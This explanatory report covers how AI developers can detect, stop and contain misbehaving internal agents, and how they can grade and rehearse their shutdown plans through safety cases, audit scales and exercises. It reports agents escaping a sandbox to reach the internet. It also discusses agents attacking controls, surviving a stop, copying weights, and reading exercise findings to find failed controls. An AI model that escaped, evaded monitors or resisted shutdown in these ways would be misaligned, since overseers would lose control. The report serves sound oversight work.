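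Another gap in the published rule in August was that it depended on somebody answering the page. OpenAI said it was working on software that would terminate an evaluation if nobody responded within a short period, and that its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". By November it had reached that goal for at least one trigger, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway.

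A connection on a system that is supposed to have none is a good trigger for an automated response. Nobody has to judge the model's intentions to see that the connection exists, and an innocent explanation is unlikely. It is much harder to automate the response to an alert that a model's reasoning looks deceptive, since the monitor may have misread the reasoning.

### False stops and late stops

A quicker decision usually means stopping more work that was harmless. How much of this a company should accept depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the extra harm from stopping late, and *F* the cost of stopping for no reason. Ignoring everything else, the company should stop at once if

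*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If a needless stop costs $100,000 in idle computers and a late one costs $10 million, the company should stop whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. With those costs, it would be a serious mistake to require responders to be fairly sure of danger before they act.

But even a good monitor will then stop a lot of innocent work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 weekly runs are dangerous. If the monitor flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms, and roughly 8% of its alerts are real. Stopping for every alert is still worthwhile at the prices above, because it costs about $10 million and avoids about $90 million in harm. But the engineer on call sees eleven false alarms for every real one. After a month of that, people get used to finding innocent explanations for alerts,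 and at some point they'll dismiss a real attack.

A 30-minute limit on responding to alerts doesn't prevent wrong dismissals, since a responder who wrongly dismisses an alert in five minutes has met the deadline. A plan must therefore require the company to track wrongly dismissed alerts as well as false and late stops. The company can estimate how many alerts were wrongly dismissed by having someone else re-examine a sample of the dismissals. Without that check, a team can improve its response times by dismissing alerts faster.

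A temporary pause makes the trade-off easier. In the invented example, the agents can take 60,000 more actions if they keep working during a 30-minute investigation. Pausing them first loses half an hour of computing if the alert is false. For a training run that can resume from a saved copy, there seems to be little reason for responders to the most severe alerts to investigate first. OpenAI's rule allows responders to pause immediately but doesn't require it until 30 minutes have passed.

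Pausing first is riskier for a service that hospitals or power companies depend on, where *F* might be larger than *L*. For such a service, the first step could be to revoke one permission or move essential customers to an older model. OpenAI says it is building towards tiered responses, with automatic shutdown reserved for severe problems. Automatic shutdown adds a danger in a public service, because anyone who learns what triggers it could bring the service down on purpose. The claim about side effects should include a test of whether someone could do this.

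### Joining the claims in a safety case

Seven claims can all be true without the system being safe, so a safety case has to explain how its claims support its conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from other safety-critical industries. In sketches of safety cases for its own models, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It asks instead for a clear argument that others can check and that ideally puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

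For the invented company, the conclusion might be "If one of our internal agents reaches the internet without permission, we will stop it before it causes serious harm." This conclusion depends on five claims, which concern detection, authority, execution, coverage and staying stopped. If each claim holds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all five hold about 77% of the time. A board member who reads five reports of 95% might not expect the plan to fail almost one time in four.

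The claims in a plan may well not fail independently. An agent that gains administrator access could switch off the monitor, hide a copy of itself and restore its own permissions, making three claims false at once. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that controls should overlap and be independent of one another, and that developers should expect models to attack the controls. A safety case for a response plan therefore needs at least one claim about how the controls depend on other systems or on each other, for instance that the shutdown system does not use the same passwords as the machines it shuts down.

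The case must also link response time to harm. A stop within 45 minutes is good enough only if the agents can't do serious damage in that time. The evidence for that comes from tests of what they can reach and do. When the company installs a more capable model, 45 minutes may be too long, even if the shutdown mechanism hasn't changed.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) set out an early version of this approach. Developers would have to show a regulator that they keep each major risk below a fixed threshold, for example 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control. Emergency response capacity would count as evidence, along with information security and safety culture. The developer would show that it can detect and manage a sudden risk. Its plan would cover notifying government officials and might include a procedure that lets a government halt a dangerous experiment.

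That makes the response plan part of the argument, but the paper doesn't explain how to turn a drill result into a probability. A company could stop its agents on time in 50 drills out of 50 and still be far from showing that the risk is as low as 1 in 100,000. The drills support the smaller claim that the company can stop its agents on time under the conditions it tested. How much anyone can rely on that claim depends on the grade of evidence behind it.

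In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying a similar idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The timing matters for response plans because the models behind the July attack were running inside the company, so a review just before public release would have come too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, since each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)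 listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and from there to customers.

The two proposals differ on who decides what is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide what is acceptable. *Affirmative safety* assigns that decision to a regulator. In OpenAI's November account, the company judges whether its own protections are sufficient.

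### Whether the argument was written backwards

One objection is that a company can write a safety case to reach the conclusion it wants. Its staff know which answer will let the training run continue. They can choose claims they expect to pass, test the shutdown switch under easy conditions and describe every failure as a lesson learned. The document's length and orderly structure might then persuade a board that would have questioned a one-page memo.

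A safety case can be wrong even when it is written in good faith. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents later escaped from. Someone writing a safety case in June could have sincerely cited those tests. The agents escaped by combining vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

A company can make a failed test harder to excuse by recording in advance what result would disprove each claim. If it records that any agent action after five minutes disproves the execution claim, and a later drill takes eight minutes, it cannot easily decide afterwards that eight was acceptable. It can still change the deadline, but the record will show that it did so after seeing the result.

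Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a safety case about threats to national security before releasing a frontier system. Any later event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. Near misses would count, as they do in aviation and nuclear power. For example, if a developer had claimed that it could stop every agent within five minutes, it would have to report a stop that took eight, even if the delay caused no harm. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released systems but notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. The proposal gives developers an incentive to make fewer and weaker claims, so someone other than the developer would have to insist on a minimum set.

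Defenders can also argue that a company without a safety case still decides whether to continue, and may do so without recording its reasons. A written argument at least lets critics find the weak claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took roughly this view of OpenAI's proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

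These replies work better against careless reasoning than against a company that controls the whole process. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in November, its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. All of these people, however diligent, belong to the organisation that wants to train the model. The objection will largely hold until someone outside the organisation can read the case and reject it.

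## Grading the evidence for a plan

One claim in a safety case may be supported by a log from last month's drill and another by only a single sentence in a policy, so readers must give them different weight. Computer-security auditors have long done the same, using scales that separate what an organisation has written down from what it does and what it has tested.

### How security auditors score a control

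The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of these scales, PRISMA, in 2007. Reviewers place each requirement on one of five levels: policy, procedures, implementation, test and integration. Suppose the requirement is that staff can revoke an agent's passwords in an emergency. A company reaches the first level by having a written rule that says so. It reaches the second by writing down who revokes the passwords, when and how, and the third by training those people and following the procedure everywhere it applies. To reach the fourth, it must routinely test the procedure and fix any problems found. At the fifth, the procedure is an ordinary part of running the company.

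PRISMA doesn't let anyone skip a level, so a working control with no written policy earns no credit. This seems harsh on a company with a good shutdown switch and poor paperwork, but if one engineer stops the agents from memory, her colleagues may not know how to do it when she is away.

US state and local governments score themselves each year on a seven-level scale in the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR). From lowest to highest, the levels are "not performed", informal practice, written policy, partly written procedures, implementation, "tested and verified", and "optimized". Testing again comes near the top. An organisation can earn the fifth level either by putting a control in place or by formally accepting the risk of going without one, so a reader can't tell from a 5 alone whether the control exists.

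Inspectors general, who are watchdogs independent of an agency's management, grade federal agencies more strictly. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), they rate an agency's security at one of five levels: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, or optimized. They generally treat the fourth level as effective. An agency moves from the third level to the fourth by measuring how well its controls perform and using the results. An AI developer at the third level could say that its engineers always follow the shutdown procedure, while one at the fourth could show how long every shutdown attempt in the past year took.

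Auditors who certify cloud companies draw a related distinction between a control's design and its operation. In a SOC 2 report, a Type 1 opinion covers whether controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 opinion also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, to test a policy of cancelling departing employees' access within a day, the auditor takes a sample of people who left and compares their departure dates with the dates their access was cancelled.

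An auditor has almost no emergency shutdowns to sample. If no emergency arose during the year, the auditor can examine the shutdown control's design but cannot say whether it operated effectively. Drills can fill that gap by providing dated instances to check. This is probably the best argument for holding them regularly, even when nobody expects to learn anything new.

None of these scales records how hard the test was, which is a weakness when they are used to judge AI developers. A control that passes an easy check every quarter can score as well as one that has withstood a month of skilled attack.

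### Published grades for AI developers

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) was an early attempt to grade what AI developers publish. It proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them concrete, and six grades. It also suggests ways for outsiders to apply the rubric, including surveys, audits and Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, read one another's reasons and then grade again. Of these, only an audit would normally give graders information the company hadn't already published.

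In December 2025, researchers used a much finer scale to grade the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published the quotations and reasoning behind every score. In the original version, overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

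Publishing the reasons for the scores is a strength, since a company that disagrees with a score can point to the sentence the graders overlooked. But the graders assessed the framework, so a developer could score well for describing an excellent shutdown procedure that it had never run. In PRISMA's terms, the study mostly covers policy and procedures rather than testing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, examined how companies monitor and control the models they use internally. In *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), it reported finding no public control plan from either Anthropic or OpenAI, but it listed related commitments. Anthropic had promised that once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers, it would make an affirmative case that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing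 misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model once the company rated its cybersecurity risk "High". Both commitments have a specific trigger and bind the company to more than a vague statement would, but neither shows that the safeguard exists yet.

The Institute's broader index graded nine companies in the summer of 2026, and none scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the industry was weakest on existential safety, where no company scored above a C- and most got a D or lower. The expert panel acknowledged some constructive attempts but judged them "entirely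 inadequate". They included Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (filters on a model's inputs and outputs), Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, Meta's provisions on loss of control, and OpenAI's call for new governance institutions.

This category combines very different things. Testers can attack a classifier and count how often it fails. They can't test a monitoring commitment this way until it becomes a working monitor, and a call for new institutions isn't a safeguard at the company. A letter grade for the whole area fairly summarizes expert opinion, but it doesn't show a board member which safeguards have passed a test.

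The Future of Life Institute also found in its index that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for actual safety, which is a reason to put little weight on promises.

Guidelight's August 2026 assessment is the closest of these to shutdown and containment. It scored five companies from 0 to 5 on each of six practices, including having a containment plan. Anthropic scored 0 on the containment plan and 3 on each of the other five practices. OpenAI scored 3 on the containment plan, and both companies averaged 2.50 overall.

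Guidelight says it scored only public evidence, so Anthropic's 0 means Guidelight found no public containment plan. Anthropic could have a good unpublished one. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company already has a process for restricting or suspending a model and has used it. If true, this is more reassuring than a score of 3 based on documents alone. But the reply included no log or date, so an outside grader has little reason to change the score.

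Companies can fairly object that public scoring rewards disclosure and may penalise a company that does more but publishes less, since there are good reasons to keep parts of a containment plan secret. The objection is weaker when a company is graded zero, because it can say that a plan exists, when staff last tested it and who observed the test without revealing how to defeat the plan.

### Averages and the weakest claim

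Anthropic and OpenAI both average 2.50 in the Guidelight assessment, but they differ on containment plans, the difference that matters most in an emergency. On the public record, OpenAI had some kind of containment plan and scored 3, while Anthropic had none and scored 0. Anthropic scored 3 on each of the other five practices, for a total of 15, and OpenAI's scores on those five must add up to 12. In the average, Anthropic's three-point lead on other practices offsets its lack of a containment plan.

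Averaging makes sense when a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. A student who is poor at chemistry but good at history may still do well. In a response plan, a good monitor doesn't compensate for a missing off switch, because staff who learn about an attack within a minute still can't stop it. Averaging also treats each step on the scale as equal, but going from no plan to a written one may be worth far more, or far less, than going from an untested switch to a tested one.

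Changing the weights changes the result, but someone has to choose them, and a company can still make up for a zero on one practice by doing well enough on the others. If the containment plan counts for half of the total and the other five practices share the rest equally, Anthropic gets 1.5 and OpenAI gets 2.7.

Federal inspectors general have faced a similar choice about how to combine scores. They used to rate each area of an agency's security by its most common score, but later guidance moved them to a calculated average, which they can overrule with their own judgement. If an area has scores of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the most common score is 4, which would count as effective, while the average is 2.8 and the lowest is 1. The lowest score is the most useful of the three if one of the two weak controls is the one that has to work during an attack.

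A plan should normally be graded no higher than its weakest essential part. In the invented company's plan, stopping a dangerous agent depends on detection, authority, execution, coverage and the agent staying stopped. If the evidence for four of these is excellent but the fifth rests on somebody's word, the conclusion that the company can stop its agents is no better supported than the fifth.

Grading by the weakest claim has problems too, because it is very sensitive to mistakes. If seven claims all deserve the same level and a grader has a 10% chance, independently, of marking each one a level too low, the average falls by only 0.1 of a level in expectation. But there is about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) that at least one claim is marked too low, which would make the company's overall grade wrong. The grader can easily reduce this risk by showing the company the lowest mark before publishing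 and asking for any record that would raise it.

Using the lowest grade can also penalize a company for having a backup. If engineers can stop an agent either through the inference engine or by cutting off its network access, the method with stronger evidence should set the grade for execution, but only if no single fault can disable both.

People will also disagree about which claims are essential. Customers who rely on a model might call the claim about side effects essential, while a safety lead might accept a long outage to stop an attack. In the Guidelight scores, OpenAI's five other practices average 2.4, so at least one of them must be below 3. Whether OpenAI beats Anthropic under this method therefore depends partly on which practices fall below 3 and whether a response could succeed without them. A sensible approach is to publish the score for each claim, name the essential claims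 in advance, and treat any overall grade as describing only the weakest essential claim.

### Six levels of evidence

The scale below combines PRISMA's distinction between documentation and practice with the auditors' distinction between design and operation. It has no official standing and applies to one claim at a time.

| Level | What the developer can show | Minimum record |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Nothing that bears on the claim | None |
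| 1. Asserted | Somebody responsible says that the claim is true | A dated statement with the speaker's name or job title |
| 2. Documented | A procedure or technical description that a competent stranger could follow | The current version, with its trigger, owner, deadline and date of approval |
| 3. Rehearsed | The people responsible worked through a scenario in discussion | The scenario, who attended, each decision and its time, problems found, and who will fix them |
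| 4. Exercised | Staff carried out the action on real or closely matching systems and measured the result | The pass mark fixed beforehand, the systems and copies covered, time-stamped logs, and every failure |
| 5. Independently tested | Somebody outside the developer designed or ran the test and had access to the raw results | The tester's name and funding, the access granted, the method, the results, and what the test left out |

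A claim gets the highest level for which the developer has the minimum record. Unlike PRISMA, this scale doesn't require a developer to meet the lower levels first. A company with good drill logs but no written procedure has shown that the switch worked, and the missing procedure should be recorded as a separate fault.

The level measures how strong the evidence is, whether it supports the claim or counts against it. When Anthropic ran simulated attacks on its own monitoring and the monitoring missed half of them every time, the result was level 4 evidence that the monitoring was unreliable. A grader should therefore record the result beside each level, since a company could otherwise present a level 4 from a failed drill as support for its plan.

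Some claims don't fit every level. A tabletop discussion (level 3) can show that the engineer on call knows she may order a stop, but not that the order will reach 1,000 agents. For claims about execution and coverage, a developer might as well go straight from a written procedure to a drill. Level 3 is most informative for claims about authority and restart, where the likely failures are confusion and reluctance.

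Real incidents also count as evidence. If a developer halted an agent during one and kept the time-stamped logs, the claim that it can do so reaches level 4. The claim can gain some of the credibility of level 5 if outsiders examine those logs. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is evidence of this kind, but for a slower emergency.

A claim can have two levels of evidence, because an auditor may have seen logs that the public has not. A developer could report "documented in public, exercised according to our auditor". That would answer most of the complaint about public scoring, provided the auditor confirms it.

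### Realism, independence and recency

Two drills can both reach level 4 but deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, one company might stop 20 idle agents on a weekday morning after warning everyone, while another stops 1,000 busy ones at night as a tester tries to keep them running. A grader should therefore add three short notes to each level, on how realistic, independent and recent the evidence is.

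*Realism* covers the systems, the people and the opponent. For the opponent, developers can get some help from ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October 2026 for incidents that arise while a company is training or evaluating AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to build controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A drill in which the agent simply waits for the stop order falls well short of that assumption.

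The agencies are also concerned about agents that survive a stop. They single out copying a model's weights and running a model where nobody monitors it. A realistic test of whether an agent stays stopped would try both, using harmless stand-ins for the weights. The practices also include severity scoring, drills and independent external auditors, so a safety lead could use them as a list of claims to grade. Just ticking them off would be a mistake, because a company that holds one easy discussion a year can truthfully say that it runs drills.

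The agencies' definition of an incident also affects how realistic a test is. An event is an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the US government's abbreviation for super intelligence) only if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. Many red teams test agents with such tricks because they are easy to set up. Stopping a hijacked agent still teaches a company something useful, since it may use the same mechanism to stop an agent that departs from its task on its own. But the company's monitors may look for signs of an intruder, and an agent acting on its own may leave none.

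To assess *independence*, the grader should find out who chose the scenario, who knew about it in advance, who saw the raw logs, who paid and who could publish. If an outside firm reads only the developer's summary of its own drill, the firm's review is useful but doesn't raise the claim to level 5. Independence also matters at the lower levels. For example, an observer from another company can record that a decision took 50 minutes when everyone in the discussion remembers half an hour.

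*Recency* depends on both the date of the evidence and what has changed since. A drill from last week can be out of date if engineers moved the agents to a new cluster yesterday. A developer that drills every six months and installs a new model every two months spends about two-thirds of its time running a model that no drill has covered. It can narrow the gap by also running a drill whenever it installs a new model, moves to a new cluster or appoints a new head of security.

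Near misses provide evidence between drills. The National Law Review reports that the agencies count an event as a near miss if it stopped short of an incident but carried an immediate or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one. Each near miss that sets off an alert provides a real detection time and a real decision time at no extra cost, from people who didn't know it was coming. A company that keeps those records can update its evidence every month. But because the records include only the near misses the company noticed, they will make detection look better than it is.

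Here is how a grader might mark the invented company's seven claims in April.

| Claim | Evidence | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 planted connections in March, on live systems | 4 | Failed: two raised no alert within 10 minutes |
| Authority | One discussion in January, led by the company's own staff | 3 | Decision in 25 minutes |
| Execution | Stop order to 50 idle agents in March | 4 | Passed: last action after 3 minutes |
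| Coverage | Written method for checking the inventory | 2 | Untested |
| Staying stopped | The head of security says that nothing restarts | 1 | Untested |
| Side effects | Backup arrangements in customer contracts | 2 | Untested |
| Restart | Written rule requiring approval and a repeat of the attack | 2 | Untested |

The average level is 18 / 7, or about 2.6, but it counts the failed detection test as one of the company's two strongest points. Among the five claims on which the stop depends, the lowest level is 1, for the claim that the agents stay stopped. Next week, the safety lead should therefore have engineers repair the monitor and have someone spend an afternoon trying to restart the stopped agents through scheduled jobs and old passwords. The company would learn less from repeating the execution drill, even if the new log were cleaner.

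### Two published statements

An earlier version of Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said that the company would develop procedures for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a severe vulnerability in a public model. It also said, "We will run exercises". The grade for that sentence depends on the claim it is used to support. It is level 1 evidence that Anthropic intended to hold exercises, and the rest of the policy provides some of the scenarios. It is level 0 evidence that Anthropic has held one, because a company can promise exercises without holding any. To reach level 3, Anthropic would need to show a record of one exercise with its date, scenario, participants and problems.

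The sentence is also out of date as a commitment, because Anthropic replaced that policy with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. An auditor has to check whether the current text still contains the promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the board. A grader who quotes last year's version may credit a company for a promise it has withdrawn, or blame it for breaking one. Graders should state which version of the document each grade is based on.

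OpenAI's reply to the Guidelight assessment was about the present and the past, so it could in principle support more than Anthropic's promise. On the reply alone, the execution claim, that OpenAI can suspend a workload, reaches level 1. The company's November account of Control Room added details of how engineers stop a research job, where the check takes place and what happens if the central service fails. Those details bring the execution claim to level 2 for research jobs on the public record.

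The 35-second figure in the account doesn't justify a 4, because it seems to follow from how long the inference engines store their permissions, which makes it a property of the design. A drill might confirm the figure or reveal an engine that someone forgot to update. OpenAI may well have run such drills, but the public grade remains at level 2 until the company publishes a log or an outsider confirms having seen one.

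OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts puts its claim about authority at about level 2, though the company hasn't publicly named an individual owner. The pauses it announced in August are some evidence that it has used its process, but OpenAI is the source for those too. The description of Control Room only partly supports the claim that a stopped agent stays stopped, because the research program around the model can keep running and the description doesn't establish that the program has no other route to a model. OpenAI's next drill would be more useful if it tested for such a route instead of timing the 35 seconds again.

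## Rehearsing decisions in tabletop and full-team exercises

In the invented company's January discussion, staff took 25 minutes to decide on a stop, but they had everyone they needed in the room. At two in the morning, the engineer on call would be alone, and the person she would normally ask might be asleep. An exercise puts people in a situation closer to hers and lets observers record what they do.

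NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes exercises, which check people and plans against a simulated emergency, from tests, which measure whether a system works. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes the emergency and the participants discuss what they would do, typically for two to eight hours. In a functional exercise, people do their jobs in real or nearly real time while other staff simulate the systems and anyone who isn't taking part. A full-team exercise is a functional exercise that includes everyone with a role in the plan.

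In either format, if the engineer says "I revoke the agents' passwords", an observer records the order and the time, and the exercise continues without anyone revoking them. This can show whether people know their roles, whether anyone makes the decision, and whether the message reaches those who need it. Only a live test can show whether the passwords would stop working. A full-team exercise can still raise the claim about authority from level 3 to level 4, because that claim is about making a decision, and the engineer makes one after receiving a real page on her phone.

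### Designing an exercise

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) sets out a common method that US emergency managers follow. Combined with the NIST guide, this method gives a developer eight steps.

1. **Choose the claims.** Pick two or three that depend on people and have weak evidence. FEMA builds each target from an action, a size and a deadline, for example "within 30 minutes of the alert, the engineer on call orders a stop that covers every affected agent".
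2. **Write a short scenario.** Grance and colleagues warn that participants who get a long one often spend their time picking it apart.
3. **Prepare the new information.** Each message, or "inject", needs a time, a sender, a recipient, a channel and exact wording. A master list pairs it with the action it should prompt.
4. **Name the decision-makers.** They should be the people who would hold those roles on the night, including deputies. Grance and colleagues advise exercising senior managers and operational staff separately at first, then together.
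5. **Appoint observers.** They need to know the plan well and have a scoring sheet with the pass marks already on it. Someone else releases the messages, and others play the people who aren't there.
6. **Record the times.** The log should show when each message was due, when it went out, and when each decision followed.
7. **Write the findings.** Participants talk through what happened immediately afterwards, before they forget. The observers then compare their notes with the scoring sheets and write a report.
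8. **Fix the problems and repeat.** Every fix gets an owner and a deadline, and the company runs the failed part again.

According to Grance and colleagues, a large, complex exercise takes at least three months to plan, and a simpler one takes at least a month. A developer that deploys a new model every two months could finish planning an exercise for a model it has already replaced. It would do better to keep a few scenarios ready and change the details each time.

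Surprise exercises are hard to arrange because managers have to approve them. One solution is for a senior manager to approve a four-week window and let the person running the exercise choose the night. The page sent to staff should still include the word "exercise" so that nobody halts real agents by mistake. FEMA also calls for a plan to stop the exercise if a real emergency begins.

FEMA also recommends telling the participants in a tabletop exercise that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". The company can do this and still set a pass mark, because it is grading the claim, not the engineer. An engineer who expects a bad score to affect her pay will probably say what the plan says instead of what she would do.

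### A worked scenario: an alert at 02:10

In this invented scenario, a company's plan says that the engineer on call can order a stop alone, within 30 minutes of an alert, but it doesn't say whether she can do so when the stop would interrupt customers. The company's internal agents share inference engines with its public service, so the quickest way to stop the agents would also cut off customers. The incident lead, whom staff normally ask about anything serious, has agreed not to answer the phone during the exercise.

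| Time | What the participants learn | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Monitoring flags 12 agents that should be repairing software tests but are opening login files for the billing system | The engineer acknowledges the page by 02:15 and starts a log | Nobody has acknowledged the page by 02:15, and it goes to no one else |
| 02:16 | One agent has used a password that nobody gave it, and the monitor now flags 200 agents | She declares an incident by 02:20 because the written trigger has occurred | She waits for proof of what the agents intend |
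| 02:20 | The incident lead's phone goes to voicemail | She carries on, or tries the deputy once and then carries on | She keeps calling, or looks for someone else to approve a stop |
| 02:25 | A full stop would cut off 300 customers, two of them hospitals | By 02:40 she records a decision that halts all 200 agents, with her reason | 02:40 passes without a decision, or she leaves some agents running to avoid complaints |
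| Right after the order | The hospitals' service is about to fail | Operations orders the backup and tells both hospitals within 15 minutes | The hospitals find out when their service stops |
| 03:05 | The dashboard shows no active agents, but network records show one still sending requests | Someone checks the network records without prompting and reopens the incident | The team announces that the incident is over, on the strength of the dashboard |
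| 03:30 | A project manager asks to restart the agents because of a deadline | The team refuses until engineers have made a repair, repeated the attack and obtained the required approval | The agents restart on the project manager's word |

At 02:25, the engineer could stop everything and move the hospitals to the backup, or revoke the agents' permissions and leave the public service running. The observer should accept either decision if it covers all 200 agents and she makes it in time.

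Suppose she acknowledges the page at 02:12 and declares an incident at 02:19. She calls the incident lead three times, then the deputy, who changed teams in March and no longer carries a pager. She messages the head of research, who replies at 02:47 that the decision is hers. At 02:51 she orders the stop, 41 minutes after the alert. The claim about authority fails on two counts, because she was late and she asked for permission. At two actions a minute each, the 200 agents would have taken 4,400 more actions in the extra 11 minutes.

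FEMA tells evaluators to look for the underlying cause, and here there are two. The plan doesn't cover customers, and nobody updates the list of deputies when people change jobs. A report that concluded only that engineers should decide faster would miss both. The incident lead could fix the first within a week by adding a sentence that lets the engineer on call order any stop, including one that interrupts customers, without penalty if the alarm proves false. For the second, someone could page every deputy once a month and replace those who don't answer.

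The company should then repeat the exercise with a different engineer, since the first one now knows the answer. Even a pass would be little evidence of how the rest of the team would do. If six engineers take turns on call and one of them would freeze, testing one at random has a five in six chance of missing the problem.

Some of the alerts should also be false. If every exercise contains a real attack, the participants learn that stopping is always correct, and the company doesn't learn whether they can tell an attack from a false alarm. In one version, the engineer could learn from the 02:16 message that a colleague had approved the agents' access to the billing system that afternoon. She would pass if she confirmed the approval in the records and dismissed the alert, and fail if she took the colleague's word for it.

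### Industries that have to hold exercises

US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins must run drills or exercises at least once a year to test their security, biosafety and incident-response plans, according to the CDC's *Drills and Exercise Guidance*. The regulations don't specify precisely what the records of these exercises must contain, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Drills and Exercises Guidance*, which recommends recording which plan staff exercised, what they did and when, who took part, and what they found. It describes putting the recommended changes into the plan as only "best practice".

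A similar rule for AI developers would be easy to write and would at least produce dated records. But a developer could comply by holding an easy discussion every January, finding the same fault each time and never fixing it. A better rule would also require developers to fix the faults they find and to run an exercise after each major change.

Washington State is more specific about what an oil-spill exercise has to cover. Its Department of Ecology evaluates drills against fifteen components, taken from national guidance, and a company must demonstrate all of them within three years. They include notifying the authorities, assembling the response team, stopping the leak at its source, containing the oil, cleaning it up, and keeping detailed records of decisions. The list gives criteria but no grading scale, so on its own it doesn't establish how well a company has to perform.

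Some of this would transfer well to AI exercises. A developer that can choose its own exercises may keep practising the part it is good at, and a fixed list would eventually make it practise the rest. Separate components for stopping the leak and dealing with the spilled oil would also suit AI incidents, because the damage can continue after the agents stop. The transport and waste-disposal components would need replacing with others, such as finding every change the agents made to the company's code. A three-year cycle would be far too long for companies that replace their models every few months. An AI exercise also needs someone to play the agents and respond to what the defenders do, because agents, unlike oil, can look for a way around containment.

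Nuclear power plants face the strictest regime of the three. Under the long-standing rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each plant exercises its emergency plan every two years in front of federal evaluators. Staff must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after instruments show that the plant has crossed a set danger level. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Evaluators check whether staff chose the right emergency class, sent the notifications on time and recommended the right protection for people nearby. FEMA evaluates the authorities outside the plant. The NRC also tracks how often staff get these decisions right across exercises, drills and real events, and a plant that falls below 90% is likely to face closer inspection.

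If an exercise doesn't show that the plan works, the NRC can require another. If the NRC finds a plant's preparedness inadequate and the operator doesn't correct the problems within four months, the commission must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. Operators therefore have a strong financial reason to fix the problems an exercise reveals.

AI developers could adopt the NRC's method of timing a few decisions and having outsiders grade them. The NRC's emergency classes are harder to copy. An NRC evaluator can tell when a plant has chosen the wrong class because the plant and the regulator agreed beforehand which instrument readings belong to each one. Somani and colleagues found that AI has no agreed equivalent, so for now an evaluator can only check whether a developer followed its own thresholds. Developers also don't face the threat of closure that nuclear plants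 do, since no US agency licenses frontier models or can withdraw permission to run one after a failed exercise.

An AI agent with access to company documents might read the exercise plan and the findings. From the findings, it could learn which controls had failed and when staff were due to repair them. Developers should keep both documents where their agents can't reach them.

### Exercises involving AI companies

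The best-known early example is a tabletop exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led in June 2024, reportedly with more than 50 experts over four hours. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes it as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. CISA held a second exercise that September. In January 2025, it published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, which drew on both exercises.

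These exercises probably helped participants find out which company calls which agency and what it can disclose. But they covered an outsider's attack on an AI system and brought together people from many organisations. They weren't designed to show whether an engineer at one company would halt the company's own agents without her manager's approval.

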